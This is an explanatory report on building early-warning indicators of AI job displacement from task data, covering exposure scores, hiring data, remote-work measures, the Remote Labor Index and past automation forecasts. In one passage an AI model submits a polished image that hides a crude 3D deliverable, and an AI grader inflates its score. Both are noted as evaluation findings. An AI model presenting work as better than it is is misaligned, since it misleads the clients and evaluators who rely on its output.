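# Early-warning indicators of AI job displacement built from task-level data

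## What does an early warning of AI job displacement have to detect?

Early-warning indicators of AI job displacement are statistics that should change before unemployment does when AI takes over people's work. Economists, AI companies and government agencies have built a number of them since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. For most of them, researchers break occupations into tasks, score how well AI could do each task, and then track job postings, hiring and employment in the occupations that score high.

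The national unemployment rate is a poor early warning of AI job displacement because it averages over all workers. In a March 2026 study, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, considered a "Great Recession for white-collar workers" in which unemployment doubles from 3 to 6 percent among the quarter of US workers whose occupations are most exposed to AI. The effect on those workers would be severe, but the national rate would rise by only about three quarters of a point, which can also happen in an ordinary slowdown.

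Displacement here means the loss of jobs or hiring because AI does work that people used to do. Reallocation means the movement of workers and hiring between occupations, with or without a net loss of jobs. A clerk who loses a job to AI and becomes a care assistant has been both displaced and reallocated, and the number of people in work has not changed.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

A task is a single work activity within a job, such as preparing monthly sales reports. An occupation is a group of jobs with similar tasks. The standard US list is O*NET, a database that the Department of Labor sponsors and that is partly updated every quarter. Its current release, 31.0, has 1,016 occupation titles and 18,838 task statements. Most AI exposure scores start from these statements. The scores estimate how far AI could perform or speed up an occupation's tasks, but they do not forecast job losses.

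*AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) describes a model economists use that fits task-level data. In this model, a firm needs all of its tasks done. On a car assembly line, for example, good welding cannot make up for missing brakes. The firm gives each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper, so machines take over more tasks as AI improves or gets cheaper. The number of workers the firm then needs depends on how its sales change.

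In a hypothetical occupation, workers produce sales reports that take 10 hours each: 4 to collect the figures, 4 to draft the text and 2 to go over it with the client. Buyers order 1,600 reports a month, which requires 16,000 hours, or 100 workers at 160 hours each. Once AI does the drafting at negligible cost, a report takes 6 hours. If competition forces sellers to pass on the whole saving, the price falls by 40 percent. How many more reports buyers then order depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases grow for each percent that the price drops.

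| Price elasticity of demand | Reports per month | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (buyers order no more than before) | 1,600 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 2,066 | 77 |
| 1 | 2,667 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 3,443 | 129 |

The same technology, automating the same task, removes 40 jobs in the first row and adds 29 in the last. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) gives the general rule that employment rises with productivity when the price elasticity of demand is above 1 and falls when it is below 1. This is because, if each worker produces A units at wage w, a competitive price is w/A, and employment is the quantity demanded at that price divided by A. In US cotton textiles, output per worker grew nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth grew a hundredfold, so employment rose. Later, most needs for cloth were already met, and further price cuts brought in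 few new buyers. Broadwoven textile mills employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, a fall that Bessen attributes partly to trade but mostly to technology and changing demand.

New tasks can also restore some of the work. If clients in the second row, where 77 workers remain, start paying for a sales forecast with each report, and each forecast takes a person one hour, that adds 2,066 hours of work a month, or 13 jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this reinstatement. They attribute the slower US employment growth of the preceding three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

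How the automated tasks are spread within an occupation also matters. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) found that firms want fewer workers in an occupation when AI can do more of its tasks on average. When the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, workers can shift their time to the others, which offsets part of the loss. The overall effect on employment was modest because firms that adopted AI also grew. A high exposure score is therefore a reason to watch an occupation closely, but it doesn't show whether employment there will shrink or grow.

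### The chain from capability to unemployment

If AI displaces workers, the signs should appear in a rough order. AI becomes able to do a task, people use it at work, and the mix of tasks in their jobs changes. Employers then advertise fewer openings and hire fewer people, the occupation's share of total employment falls, and finally firms lay off workers, some of whom claim unemployment benefits. No single source covers all these stages. In the United States, the main public sources are the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly survey of households; the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), a survey of employers; and the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers firms' use of AI.

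| Link | Data that record it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability | Exposure scores built on task lists | Feasibility only |
| Use at work | Census Bureau survey of firms; household surveys; AI companies' usage logs | Logs cover one company's users |
| Changed tasks | CPS answers on job activities | No reason for the change |
| Postings | Online advertisements; JOLTS vacancies | JOLTS reports by industry, not occupation |
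| Hires | CPS respondents followed from month to month; JOLTS | Few young workers in the CPS sample |
| Employment shares | Payroll records; CPS; yearly occupational employment estimates | Payroll records cover one processor's clients |
| Layoffs and claims | CPS job losses; state unemployment insurance records | Late; people never hired leave little trace |

Some of these sources have to be combined to be useful. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) estimates vacancies by occupation by dividing each industry's JOLTS count according to the occupations in that industry's online postings, which the data company Lightcast collects. The richest source on employment by age and exposure together is the private records of ADP, a large payroll processor, which the Canaries Dashboard in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses.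 For unemployment, *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2025) assembled monthly unemployment insurance data by occupation for every US state from 2010 to 2020, and found that ordinary employment statistics are an inadequate substitute for measuring an occupation's unemployment risk.

The chain from AI exposure to job loss can break at any link. Exposure scores leave out the legal, economic and social obstacles that decide whether and how fast firms adopt AI, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues stress. AI use can also spread without changing headcounts. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief by Neale Mahoney, Erika McEntarfer and Karsen Wahal for the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites Census data in which only 5 percent of firms reported any effect of AI on employment, with as many reporting gains as losses. Postings for one role can fall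 while openings in a related role offset the decline, which is why Anthropic's researchers chose to watch unemployment first. Unemployment is the closest measure of harm, but by the time it rises the harm has begun. Changes earlier in the chain leave more time to act, but many of them will not lead to job loss.

### Why hiring falls before layoffs rise

An employer whose staff can do the same work in fewer hours can shrink cheaply by not replacing people who leave. Layoffs require severance pay, hurt morale, and remove people who still do tasks that AI does not. They are also hard to reverse if the technology works less well than expected. SIEPR reports that, according to human resources executives, AI has led more often to merged roles and avoided hiring than to dismissals.

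Ahn and Carollo, who work at the Federal Reserve Board but do not speak for it, found the same pattern in the US data. Since large language models arrived, the job-finding rate has fallen more for highly AI-exposed workers in industries that advertise for AI skills than for other groups, while their job-loss rate has barely diverged. Highly exposed workers who kept their jobs changed their activities more often than before, a sign that firms were reorganizing tasks. Ahn and Carollo add that uncertainty about both the economy and AI may be holding back hiring and firing.

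An older precedent is the decline of routine jobs, such as machine operation and clerical work, which employed more than one in three American adults in the late 1980s and about one in four by the early 2010s. Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues traced who moved in and out of these jobs in *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs* (2014). In a VoxEU article, they explain that quits and dismissals account for very little of the decline. Instead, fewer people were entering these jobs, especially young people. The rate at which unemployed routine manual workers returned to routine manual jobs also fell, from 23 percent before the decline began to 14 percent in 2009–2012.

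A fall in hiring can barely change an occupation's total employment. In an occupation of 1,000 people where 100 leave and 100 join each year, cutting hiring to 80 lowers the total to 980 after a year. Survey noise could easily hide that 2 percent drop, although a fifth of the openings have gone. If workers also quit less because other employers are hiring less, perhaps only 80 leave, and the total stays at 1,000. The loss falls on people who would have joined, many of them young, which is why so much research concerns the weaker hiring of workers in their early twenties. Unemployment figures may also miss them. The CPS classifies unemployed people by their previous job, as Anthropic's researchers point out, and a new graduate often has none, or stops looking and leaves the labor force.

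Displacement need not always show up first in hiring. In *Displacement Is Endogenous*, Fofanah (2026) simulated a labor market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. When AI cost 70 percent of the human wage, people lost 12.2 jobs on average, 7.2 through layoffs and 5.0 through reduced hiring. When AI cost the same as people, there were no layoffs, yet unemployment rose the most, by 9.2 percentage points compared with 4.1 at the lower price, because cheaper AI also led firms to expand. The simulation is little guide to the size of real effects, but it does suggest monitoring layoffs as AI gets cheaper, since a warning system that tracks only hiring could miss a shift toward layoffs.

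### What a good indicator must do

The approach used to evaluate warnings of banking crises also suits warnings of AI job displacement. *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (Bank for International Settlements, 2013) judges indicators by how well they serve the decision a policymaker faces, so a signal's timing and stability count along with its accuracy.

Lead time, the interval between a warning and the harm it warns of, has to be long enough for the intended response. An unemployment office might add staff in a few months, while a college needs years to redesign a degree. A warning system can also raise false alarms, when no displacement follows a warning, or miss displacement that does occur. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. An agency that reacts to every 5 percent dip in job postings will raise many false alarms, while one that waits for a 30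 percent dip will miss slower declines. Where to set the threshold is a policy judgment about how much harm each kind of error does.

Sample size limits how far anyone can reduce the risk of missing real displacement. Anthropic's researchers estimated that the smallest change their method could detect was a rise of about 1 percentage point in unemployment among exposed workers. From a base of 3 percent, that is a one-third increase in the unemployment rate.

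The indicator must also separate AI's effect from other causes. Higher interest rates can reduce job postings too, and a credit squeeze calls for a different remedy than automation does. Finally, the indicator should be hard to manipulate. Brookings, the Washington research institute, points out that blaming AI for a hiring freeze can make a chief executive look better than admitting to over-hiring after the pandemic. Any indicator that relies on companies' own explanations is vulnerable to such misreporting.

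### Comparing exposed and unexposed occupations

To separate AI's effect from everything else that moves the labor market, most studies compare occupations more and less exposed to AI before and after a date, usually the release of ChatGPT. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. In the SIEPR brief, for example, the unemployment rate rose from 2022 to 2026 by 0.77 percentage points for the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 for the least exposed fifth. The difference is −0.08 points, so the exposed group did slightly better, and the rise in both looks like a general weakening of the labor market.

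The subtraction isolates the effect of AI only if unemployment in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is open to doubt. In Anthropic's data, the most exposed workers earned 47 percent more than the unexposed ones and were almost four times as likely to hold a graduate degree. When COVID-19 struck, unemployment rose much more among the unexposed, whose work was more often in person. The two groups may also respond differently to changes in interest rates.

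Comparing exposed and unexposed workers also assumes that what happens to one group does not affect the other. Suppose each group starts with 100 workers, and AI displaces 5 exposed workers who all find work in the unexposed group. The counts are now 95 and 105, a gap of 10 percent of the starting level, although total employment has not changed. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) notes that such moves can enlarge the measured decline. The method can also err in the opposite direction. If AI weakened the job market equally for both groups, the difference between them would be zero and the method would detect no effect.

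Meng and Chen are mainly concerned with studies that find no effect. Employed Americans spent only 4 to 6 percent of their work hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, so even severe displacement per hour of AI use would reduce employment only slightly. In their extreme benchmark, every hour that workers report saving becomes lost employment, which is a response of 0.36 on their scale. They then re-estimated a comparison in which the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, had found no clear effect. The data were compatible with any response up to 0.39, and so could not rule out the extreme case. The calculation depends on several assumptions about how AI hours are spread across occupations, and Meng and Chen made some of their choices after seeing the results.

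## Which tasks can be done remotely, and what does that say about automation?

One way to identify the occupations that AI may reach first is to look for work that people can do from home. Remote workers receive instructions and send back results through a computer, and a software agent (an AI program that carries out multi-step work on a computer) can use the same channel. Automating in-person work takes robots as well as software, so if software improves faster than robots, AI should take over computer-only work first. Economists used similar reasoning in the 2000s to forecast which jobs would move abroad.

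In an essay for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Matthew Barnett wrote that language and vision systems had advanced quickly, while a robot able to clean a whole suburban house still seemed years away. He counted work as remote if a person can do it entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection. A task has this property, called remote feasibility, even if no one now does it at home.

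Software faces one fewer obstacle in jobs that can be done remotely, but the people who do those jobs also bring experience, judgment and legal responsibility. Remote feasibility could therefore be a good guide to the order in which AI reaches jobs but a poor guide to how soon.

### Which jobs could people do from home?

The best-known estimate of remote feasibility comes from *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020), written during the pandemic to find out how many people could keep working under lockdown. Dingel and Neiman used two O*NET surveys in which workers describe their occupation, one about working conditions and one about activities, with about 25 respondents per question in a typical occupation. They chose 15 conditions that clearly prevent someone from working entirely at home. If any of these held for an occupation, they classified the whole occupation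 as impossible to do from home, and otherwise as feasible.

They then matched these labels to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' counts of workers in each occupation. Some conditions excluded far more jobs than others, and many jobs met several.

| Condition in the O*NET surveys | US jobs that meet it | Jobs excluded by this condition alone |
|---|---|---|
| Most working time in protective or safety equipment | 39% | 2.7% |
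| Most working time spent walking or running | 29% | 0.1% |
| Working directly with the public is very important | 22% | 8.6% |
| Email less than once a month | 17% | 0.6% |
| Operating vehicles or equipment is very important | 6% | 1.0% |

The jobs that could be done remotely made up 37 percent of US employment. Because they tend to pay better, they accounted for 46 percent of wages, assuming all occupations work the same hours. All computer and mathematical jobs could be done remotely, as could 65 percent of office and administrative jobs, but no construction jobs could.

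Dingel and Neiman call the 37 percent an upper bound because they ignored anything that makes working from home difficult but not impossible. They classified 98 percent of teachers as able to work from home, which made sense in the spring of 2020, and reversing that decision would lower the total by about six percentage points. They also checked the method by scoring each occupation themselves, which gave 32 percent of jobs and 42 percent of wages in the first version of the paper.

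The condition about the public is the most troublesome one for anticipating automation. Without it, the share of jobs that can be done remotely would rise from 37 to about 46 percent. The survey-based method classified travel agents, telephone operators and reservation clerks as unable to work from home, whereas the two economists' own scoring classified all three as able to. Much of their work is conversation by phone or message, which a software agent can conduct without a body. The survey-based method also classified childcare workers as able to work from home, so a watch list copied from its labels would include them and leave out telephone operators.

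Across 26 European countries, the shares predicted from the labels closely matched the shares of people who started working from home because of COVID-19. This match is evidence about who could stay home in an emergency, but it doesn't directly show which work software can do.

### Labelling tasks instead of occupations

Barnett had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, label every task in O*NET as remote or in-person, and he reviewed a small random selection by hand. About 34 percent of tasks were labelled remote. But only 13 percent of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labelled remote, and only 18 percent had all of their top three.

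Barnett was surprised at how far this fell below 37 percent. He attributes the gap to the different purposes of the two exercises. During the pandemic, people lowered their standards for doing a job adequately from a distance, as when doctors saw patients by video. Barnett wanted to identify tasks that an AI agent controlling a computer might soon take over, and a doctor's examination is a poor candidate.

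Dingel and Neiman's 37 percent is a share of jobs, so occupations with more workers count for more, while Barnett's 13 percent is a share of occupations. Dingel and Neiman also treated an occupation as remote unless some condition excluded it, whereas Barnett's top-five test requires all five tasks to be remote.

Such a test is hard to pass by chance. If 34 percent of tasks were remote and scattered at random, the chance that five out of five were remote would be 0.34⁵, or about 0.5 percent, and the chance for three out of three would be about 4 percent. The actual figures of 13 and 18 percent are much higher because remote tasks cluster in the same occupations. Even so, if occupations list similar numbers of tasks, the 13 percent of occupations that are fully remote account for at most 13 of the 34 percentage points, so more than 60 percent of remote tasks are in occupations that also involve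 in-person work. An indicator that followed only fully remote occupations would miss AI's effect on those tasks.

### One occupation under three scoring rules

Property claims adjusters decide how much an insurer pays after a fire or flood. In this invented example, the occupation has ten tasks, which workers have rated for importance from 1 to 5.

| Task | Importance | Remote? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the damaged building | 4.8 | No |
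| Estimate repair costs | 4.6 | Yes |
| Interview the policyholder | 4.4 | Yes |
| Negotiate the settlement | 4.3 | Yes |
| Write the claim report | 4.1 | Yes |
| Check what the policy covers | 3.9 | Yes |
| Photograph the damage | 3.5 | No |
| Update claim records | 3.2 | Yes |
| Meet contractors on site | 3.0 | No |
| Testify in court | 2.2 | No |

Six of the ten tasks are remote, so the occupation scores 60 percent on a simple share of tasks. Weighting by importance gives 64 percent, because the remote tasks' ratings add up to 24.5 out of a total of 38.0. If an occupation counts as remote when it scores above half, the adjuster is remote under either rule. The all-top-five rule labels the adjuster not remote, because the most important task, inspecting the building, is not remote. Dingel and Neiman's method would also exclude the occupation if its workers rated inspecting structures as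 very important, which is one of the method's 15 conditions.

Now suppose that insurers start accepting photographs from customers, and the rating for inspecting the building drops from 4.8 to 3.8. The simple share stays at 60 percent and the weighted share rises to 66 percent. But inspection falls to sixth place, so the top five tasks are all remote and the occupation's label changes. This change in a single rating could also come from surveying a different group of workers.

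The best rule depends on the harm the indicator should anticipate. A share of tasks suits the case where an employer might need fewer adjusters because software writes the reports and checks the policies. The all-top-five rule suits the more extreme case where software replaces the adjuster altogether. None of the three rules counts hours. If the four in-person tasks take 25 hours of a 40-hour week, software that did all six remote tasks would free only 15 hours, or 38 percent of the adjuster's time.

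### What employers actually offer

Remote adoption, meaning how much work people do or employers advertise as remote, is separate from how much work could be done remotely. *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space* (Hansen, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) measures it from the text of nearly 600 million job postings published between January 2014 and June 2026 in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A posting counts as remote if it offers at least one day a week away from the workplace, so the measure includes hybrid jobs.

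Keyword searches handle such text badly. A search for "work from home" also picks up a posting for "work from home care facilities", and a posting that mentions a "Home Office work permit" has nothing to do with remote work. The researchers therefore trained a language model:

1. They cut the postings into passages of about 45 words, and had three people read each of 10,000 passages and decide whether it offered remote work.
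2. They took DistilBERT, a small open-source language model, and trained it on 900,000 passages from job postings so that it adapted to the way employers write them.
3. They trained it further on part of the human judgments, and tested it on 4,050 passages that they had held back.
4. They ran it on every passage, and counted a posting as remote if at least one of its passages offered remote work.

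The model agreed with the human readers on 98 percent of the test passages, but only about 2 percent of passages in ordinary postings offer remote work, so a program that never flagged anything would also be right about 98 percent of the time. After adjustment for how rare such offers are, 63 percent of the passages the model flags are genuine offers. The figure for the best general-purpose AI models is 48 to 55 percent, and GPT-5.5 costs several hundred times as much to use. The trend is probably more reliable than the exact level.

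The share of US job postings that offer remote work rose from about 3.5 percent in 2019 to between 9 and 10 percent in mid-2026. In the United Kingdom it reached nearly 17 percent. These shares are lower than the actual share of work done remotely, because some employers leave remote work to negotiation and don't mention it in the posting. About a quarter of full US workdays in 2025 were remote.

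Whether a job can be done remotely only weakly predicts whether employers offer it remotely. In the US occupations that Dingel and Neiman classified as possible to do remotely, an average of 16 percent of postings offered remote work in 2025, compared with 4 percent in the others. The share in individual occupations ranged from almost none to 59 percent in the first group and from none to 38 percent in the second. Hansen and colleagues also found large differences between employers in the same industry that were hiring for the same occupations. They conclude that remote work depends heavily on how managers choose to organize a job.

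Whether a job can be done remotely is more relevant to anticipating automation than whether it currently is. A bookkeeper who must come to the office every day has the same tasks as one who works from home, and software can be applied to both. Actual remote work might still be informative, because an employer with remote staff has probably already put instructions and results into digital form, which an AI agent also needs. Nobody in this research has tested that. Actual remote work also makes AI's effects harder to isolate, since it may itself have reduced hiring of junior staff.

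### Testing AI on work that people did remotely

If software were limited mainly by its inability to do physical work, AI agents should do well on jobs that people have already done remotely. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 240 freelance projects. The index was built by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies AI training data.

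The Remote Labor Index started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. It excluded categories that require physical work, such as local photography, those whose results take a long time to judge, such as search engine optimization, and those whose output evaluators could not easily inspect on a web platform, such as back-end programming. The researchers then hired 358 experienced freelancers, collected 550 projects, mostly past work, and kept 240 after checking and cleaning. Each project consists of the client's brief, the input files and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633.

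An AI agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Human evaluators judge whether it meets the brief at least as well as the professional's version and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass. At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed six of 240 projects, or 2.5 percent.

The top score has since risen to 15.8 percent, or about 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026), which also reports results for two other new models.

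| Agent or model | Tested | Automation rate | Budget per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | July 2026 | 6.3% | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | July 2026 | 8.3% | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | July 2026 | 15.8% | $150 |

Better models are only part of the reason for the sixfold rise in nine months. The 2026 tests gave agents up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticized each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had three times the budget of the other two, because it costs more to run. With 240 projects, sampling error is about 5 percentage points in either direction. A figure of 16.1 percent that circulated in July came from the first 218 projects judged, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 explained in *AI打工大排行* (2026).

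People completed all 240 projects remotely, so any method that uses remote feasibility to judge whether work is open to automation would label all of them as open to it. The best AI tested failed on about five in six. Within computer-only work, remote feasibility therefore doesn't help distinguish the projects AI can do from the ones it can't.

The length of a project is also a weak guide to whether AI can complete it. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall as projects took people longer. Models finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled musician can do quickly. For the earlier agents, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* attributes 46 percent of failures to poor quality and 36 percent to incomplete work, with some overlap. Successes were concentrated in audio work, image generation,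 report writing and data retrieval. An indicator would need to distinguish between kinds of computer work at least that finely.

The index is also expensive to maintain, because nobody has found a substitute for human judges. When the Center for AI Safety had an AI agent do the grading, it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 percent, while human evaluators gave it 6.3 percent. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice. The AI judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, but using its scores to estimate how much work AI can do would have raised a false alarm.

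The automation rate comes from projects that lean toward design, video, audio and 3D modelling. They exclude back-end programming, which AI does comparatively well, and customer service and tutoring, which depend on live contact with people. The rate is therefore not the share of all remote work that AI can do. Mazeika and colleagues found that O*NET's list of occupations fits freelance work poorly, so they used Upwork's categories, which makes it harder to connect the scores to official employment statistics.

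Tests built on O*NET fill part of that gap. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that AI's ability mostly rises gradually across many tasks, rather than jumping suddenly in narrow groups of them. If that continues, a monitor can expect to see capability improving across many occupations before it is good enough in any one of them, which would give more warning time.

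OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services on Upwork was shifting as AI use grew, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this finding, but the finding is consistent with elastic demand, in which cheaper production can bring in enough new orders to keep people employed.

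### What a yes-or-no label leaves out

A remote label records where a person could do a task, but it leaves out several factors that determine whether an employer can automate the task.

Much of what workers know is tacit, learned on the job and never written down. An assistant who prepares a monthly report may know that one regional office always sends its figures late, and which manager to call. The Remote Labor Index largely removes the need for such knowledge, because its organizers made sure that every brief contained enough information to finish the project. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that high scores on such self-contained tests would not mean that AI can take over whole digital professions.

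Epoch AI has since tested models on work closer to ordinary employment. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), AI models attempted tasks that the organization's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and had to gather the context themselves. In an earlier trial in February, AI had failed every task that one researcher set from his own job. By October, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65 percent of the available points on average. This score is not comparable with the 15.8 percent on the Remote Labor Index, because work can earn most of the points and still be unusable. The result does suggest that missing context is becoming less of an obstacle.

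A therapist and a salesperson can both work by video, but some of their clients may want a human being, which would make the work harder to automate. Dingel and Neiman's condition about working with the public looks misplaced for telephone operators, but for these jobs it may happen to give the right answer about automation. Neither the surveys behind the remote labels nor the tests of AI's ability measure whether customers will accept a machine.

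Liability may also lead employers to keep a person on a task long after software can do it. An engineer can check bridge drawings from home, but in many places the law requires a licensed person to sign them, and that person answers for mistakes. The Remote Labor Index measures only whether a client would accept the work. An employer also has to consider who pays if an accepted floor plan turns out to be wrong.

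Finally, the label treats all in-person work as out of reach of automation. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, which make up 34 percent of working hours, although mostly in limited settings. Driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed, while nursing and general repair are not. For now, cost protects most of this work. Robots are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3 percent of job tasks, and at past rates of price decline that share would take 40 years to reach 10 percent. The argument that AI will reach computer work first therefore holds up, but mainly because robots are expensive. A sudden drop in their price would undermine it, and a warning system that tracks only remote-feasible occupations would not detect the change.

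If people keep the in-person work, the effect of automation on office workers depends partly on how many of them can move into it. Barnett modelled the economy with remote and in-person work as two inputs, and varied how easily one can replace the other. In his model, automating all remote work roughly doubles US output if the two replace each other poorly, and increases it more than tenfold if they replace each other easily. He favours the second case, partly because output fell less than many economists expected when so many people started working from home in 2020, though he admits this could also mean that more work could be done remotely than anyone had thought. Both results assume that about half of the displaced remote workers switch to in-person tasks. If fewer can switch, the same technology would bring more displacement and less reallocation.

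## Did earlier task-based warnings come true?

Economists have used task data to warn of large job losses before, and enough time has passed to check several of those warnings. A warning can rank occupations in the wrong order, exaggerate the losses or get the timing wrong. Employers may also keep the jobs even when the warning is right that someone cheaper could do the work.

### Jobs that could move abroad

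In 2007, the Princeton economist Alan Blinder scored US occupations from 0 to 100 by how easily employers could move them abroad. The score depended on whether the work must be done in a particular place and whether its quality suffers when it is done from a distance. A janitor has to be in the building, while a data entry clerk, a programmer or a call-center worker can be anywhere. In effect, Blinder was scoring whether jobs could be done remotely, 13 years before Dingel and Neiman did. He concluded that employers could move between 22 and 29 percent of US jobs abroad.

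Other measures gave a similar total. For *Alternative Measures of Offshorability*, Blinder and Alan Krueger asked workers about their own jobs and had professional coders rate the same jobs. Every version put the share of offshorable jobs near 25 percent, though their three preferred measures agreed only 70 to 80 percent of the time.

Adam Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, checked the ranking a decade later by matching Blinder's scores to Census Bureau data on 414 occupations. He found no relationship between an occupation's score and its job growth. Of the 26 occupations that Blinder considered most at risk, 15 had added jobs and 11 had cut them, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019). The 26 together had lost fewer than 200,000 jobs in ten years.

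Many of these jobs became remote but stayed in the country. The share of employed Americans working at home rose from 3.3 percent in 2000 to 5.2 percent in 2017. Over the decade after Blinder's warning, it rose most in the occupations he had scored highest, so his score did anticipate a change in where Americans worked.

Ozimek was chief economist at Upwork, which profits from remote work, so an independent check is useful. *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?* (Atalay 2020), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, averaged Blinder's index with a similar one by J. Bradford Jensen and Lori Kletzer. Occupational groups with higher scores grew more slowly between 2010 and 2019, but the combined index accounted for only 6.5 percent of the variation in growth. Jensen and Kletzer's index gives higher scores to routine tasks, which may be why Atalay found a weak link where Ozimek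 found none.

The assumption that jobs that could move abroad would disappear was wrong partly because moving some work abroad can help a company grow at home. Wright (2013) found that US offshoring from 2001 to 2007 displaced many workers and created many jobs, with a negligible net effect. In *The Labor Market Effects of Offshoring by U.S. Multinational Firms*, Brian Kovak and co-authors found that when a multinational's foreign affiliates expanded employment by 10 percent, employment at the US parent rose by 1.3 percent. But when multinationals moved stages of their own production abroad, employment fell at purely domestic firms in the same industry.

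Blinder's warning may also have been early. After the pandemic, the economist Richard Baldwin told people who can work from home to be "very scared" of cheaper competitors abroad (Fortune, 2022). *American Companies are Offshoring High-Paying, Remote-Friendly Jobs* (2025, updated October 2026), from the workforce data company Revelio Labs, reports that US employers' remote-friendly jobs have grown 42 percent faster abroad than at home since 2019. Their other jobs show no such difference. This is not evidence that US jobs disappeared, because employment can grow in both places at once. It does suggest that whether a job could be done remotely began to affect its location only once employers had learned to manage people remotely, more than a decade after Blinder's warning.

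### How 70 labels became 47 percent

In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, reconstructed how they reached the figure:

1. From 702 occupations, Frey and Osborne picked 70 that they felt confident about. With machine learning researchers at an Oxford workshop, they read each job's O*NET description and judged whether computers could do all of its tasks, given enough data. They answered yes for 37.
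2. They chose nine O*NET ratings for things they thought machines did badly, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion.
3. They fitted a statistical model that predicted the 70 labels from the nine ratings, and used it to give all 702 occupations a probability of automation.
4. They counted every worker in an occupation with a probability of 0.7 or more as being at high risk.

Coelli and Borland doubt many of the labels. The workshop classified accountants and auditors as fully automatable, for example, although their tasks include interviewing staff and interpreting a company's results. The instruction to assume enough data also left out the work of collecting it, which is a large part of many jobs. Occupations that need more manual dexterity came out with higher probabilities of automation, although the theory behind the model was that dexterity would protect them.

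The final count also depends heavily on an arbitrary cut-off. At the original threshold, Coelli and Borland got 48 percent instead of 47 because they used slightly different employment figures.

| Probability that counts as "high risk" | Share of US workers at high risk |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 64% |
| 0.7 or more (Frey and Osborne's choice) | 48% |
| 0.9 or more | 31% |
| 0.95 or more | 17% |

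Frey and Osborne also treated their automation probabilities as a rough timeline. Most occupations had a probability close to either 0 or 1, and they took this to mean that one wave of automation would come soon and another much later. Coelli and Borland think the gap in the middle is more likely a product of the method. Models of this type tend to predict probabilities near 0 or 1 when they are trained on labels that split almost evenly between yes and no. The procedure also did not measure when a technology would arrive.

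Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected that people with the same job title do different work. They related the tasks that individual workers reported in an international skills survey to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, then recalculated the risk for each worker. They estimated that 9 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, later used a similar approach and estimated 10 percent for the United States and 14 percent on average across countries.

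The lower figure is not necessarily the better one. Coelli and Borland argue that most of the gap arises because the survey sorts workers into only 39 occupational groups, which blurs real differences between occupations. The 9 percent estimate also depends on the 70 original labels, because Arntz and her colleagues fitted their model to Frey and Osborne's probabilities. Similar data thus produced estimates of 47 or 9 percent, depending on how researchers grouped the workers, which is a good reason to distrust any single headline share of "jobs at risk".

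### What happened to the high-risk occupations

Employment in Frey and Osborne's high-risk occupations grew by about 7 percent between 2013 and 2018, compared with 11 percent in other occupations. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), which used the organization's own risk scores, found that employment across 21 countries grew by 6 percent in the riskier half of occupations and 18 percent in the safer half from 2012 to 2019. Total employment rose in every country during those years, and it did not grow more slowly in countries with more jobs at risk.

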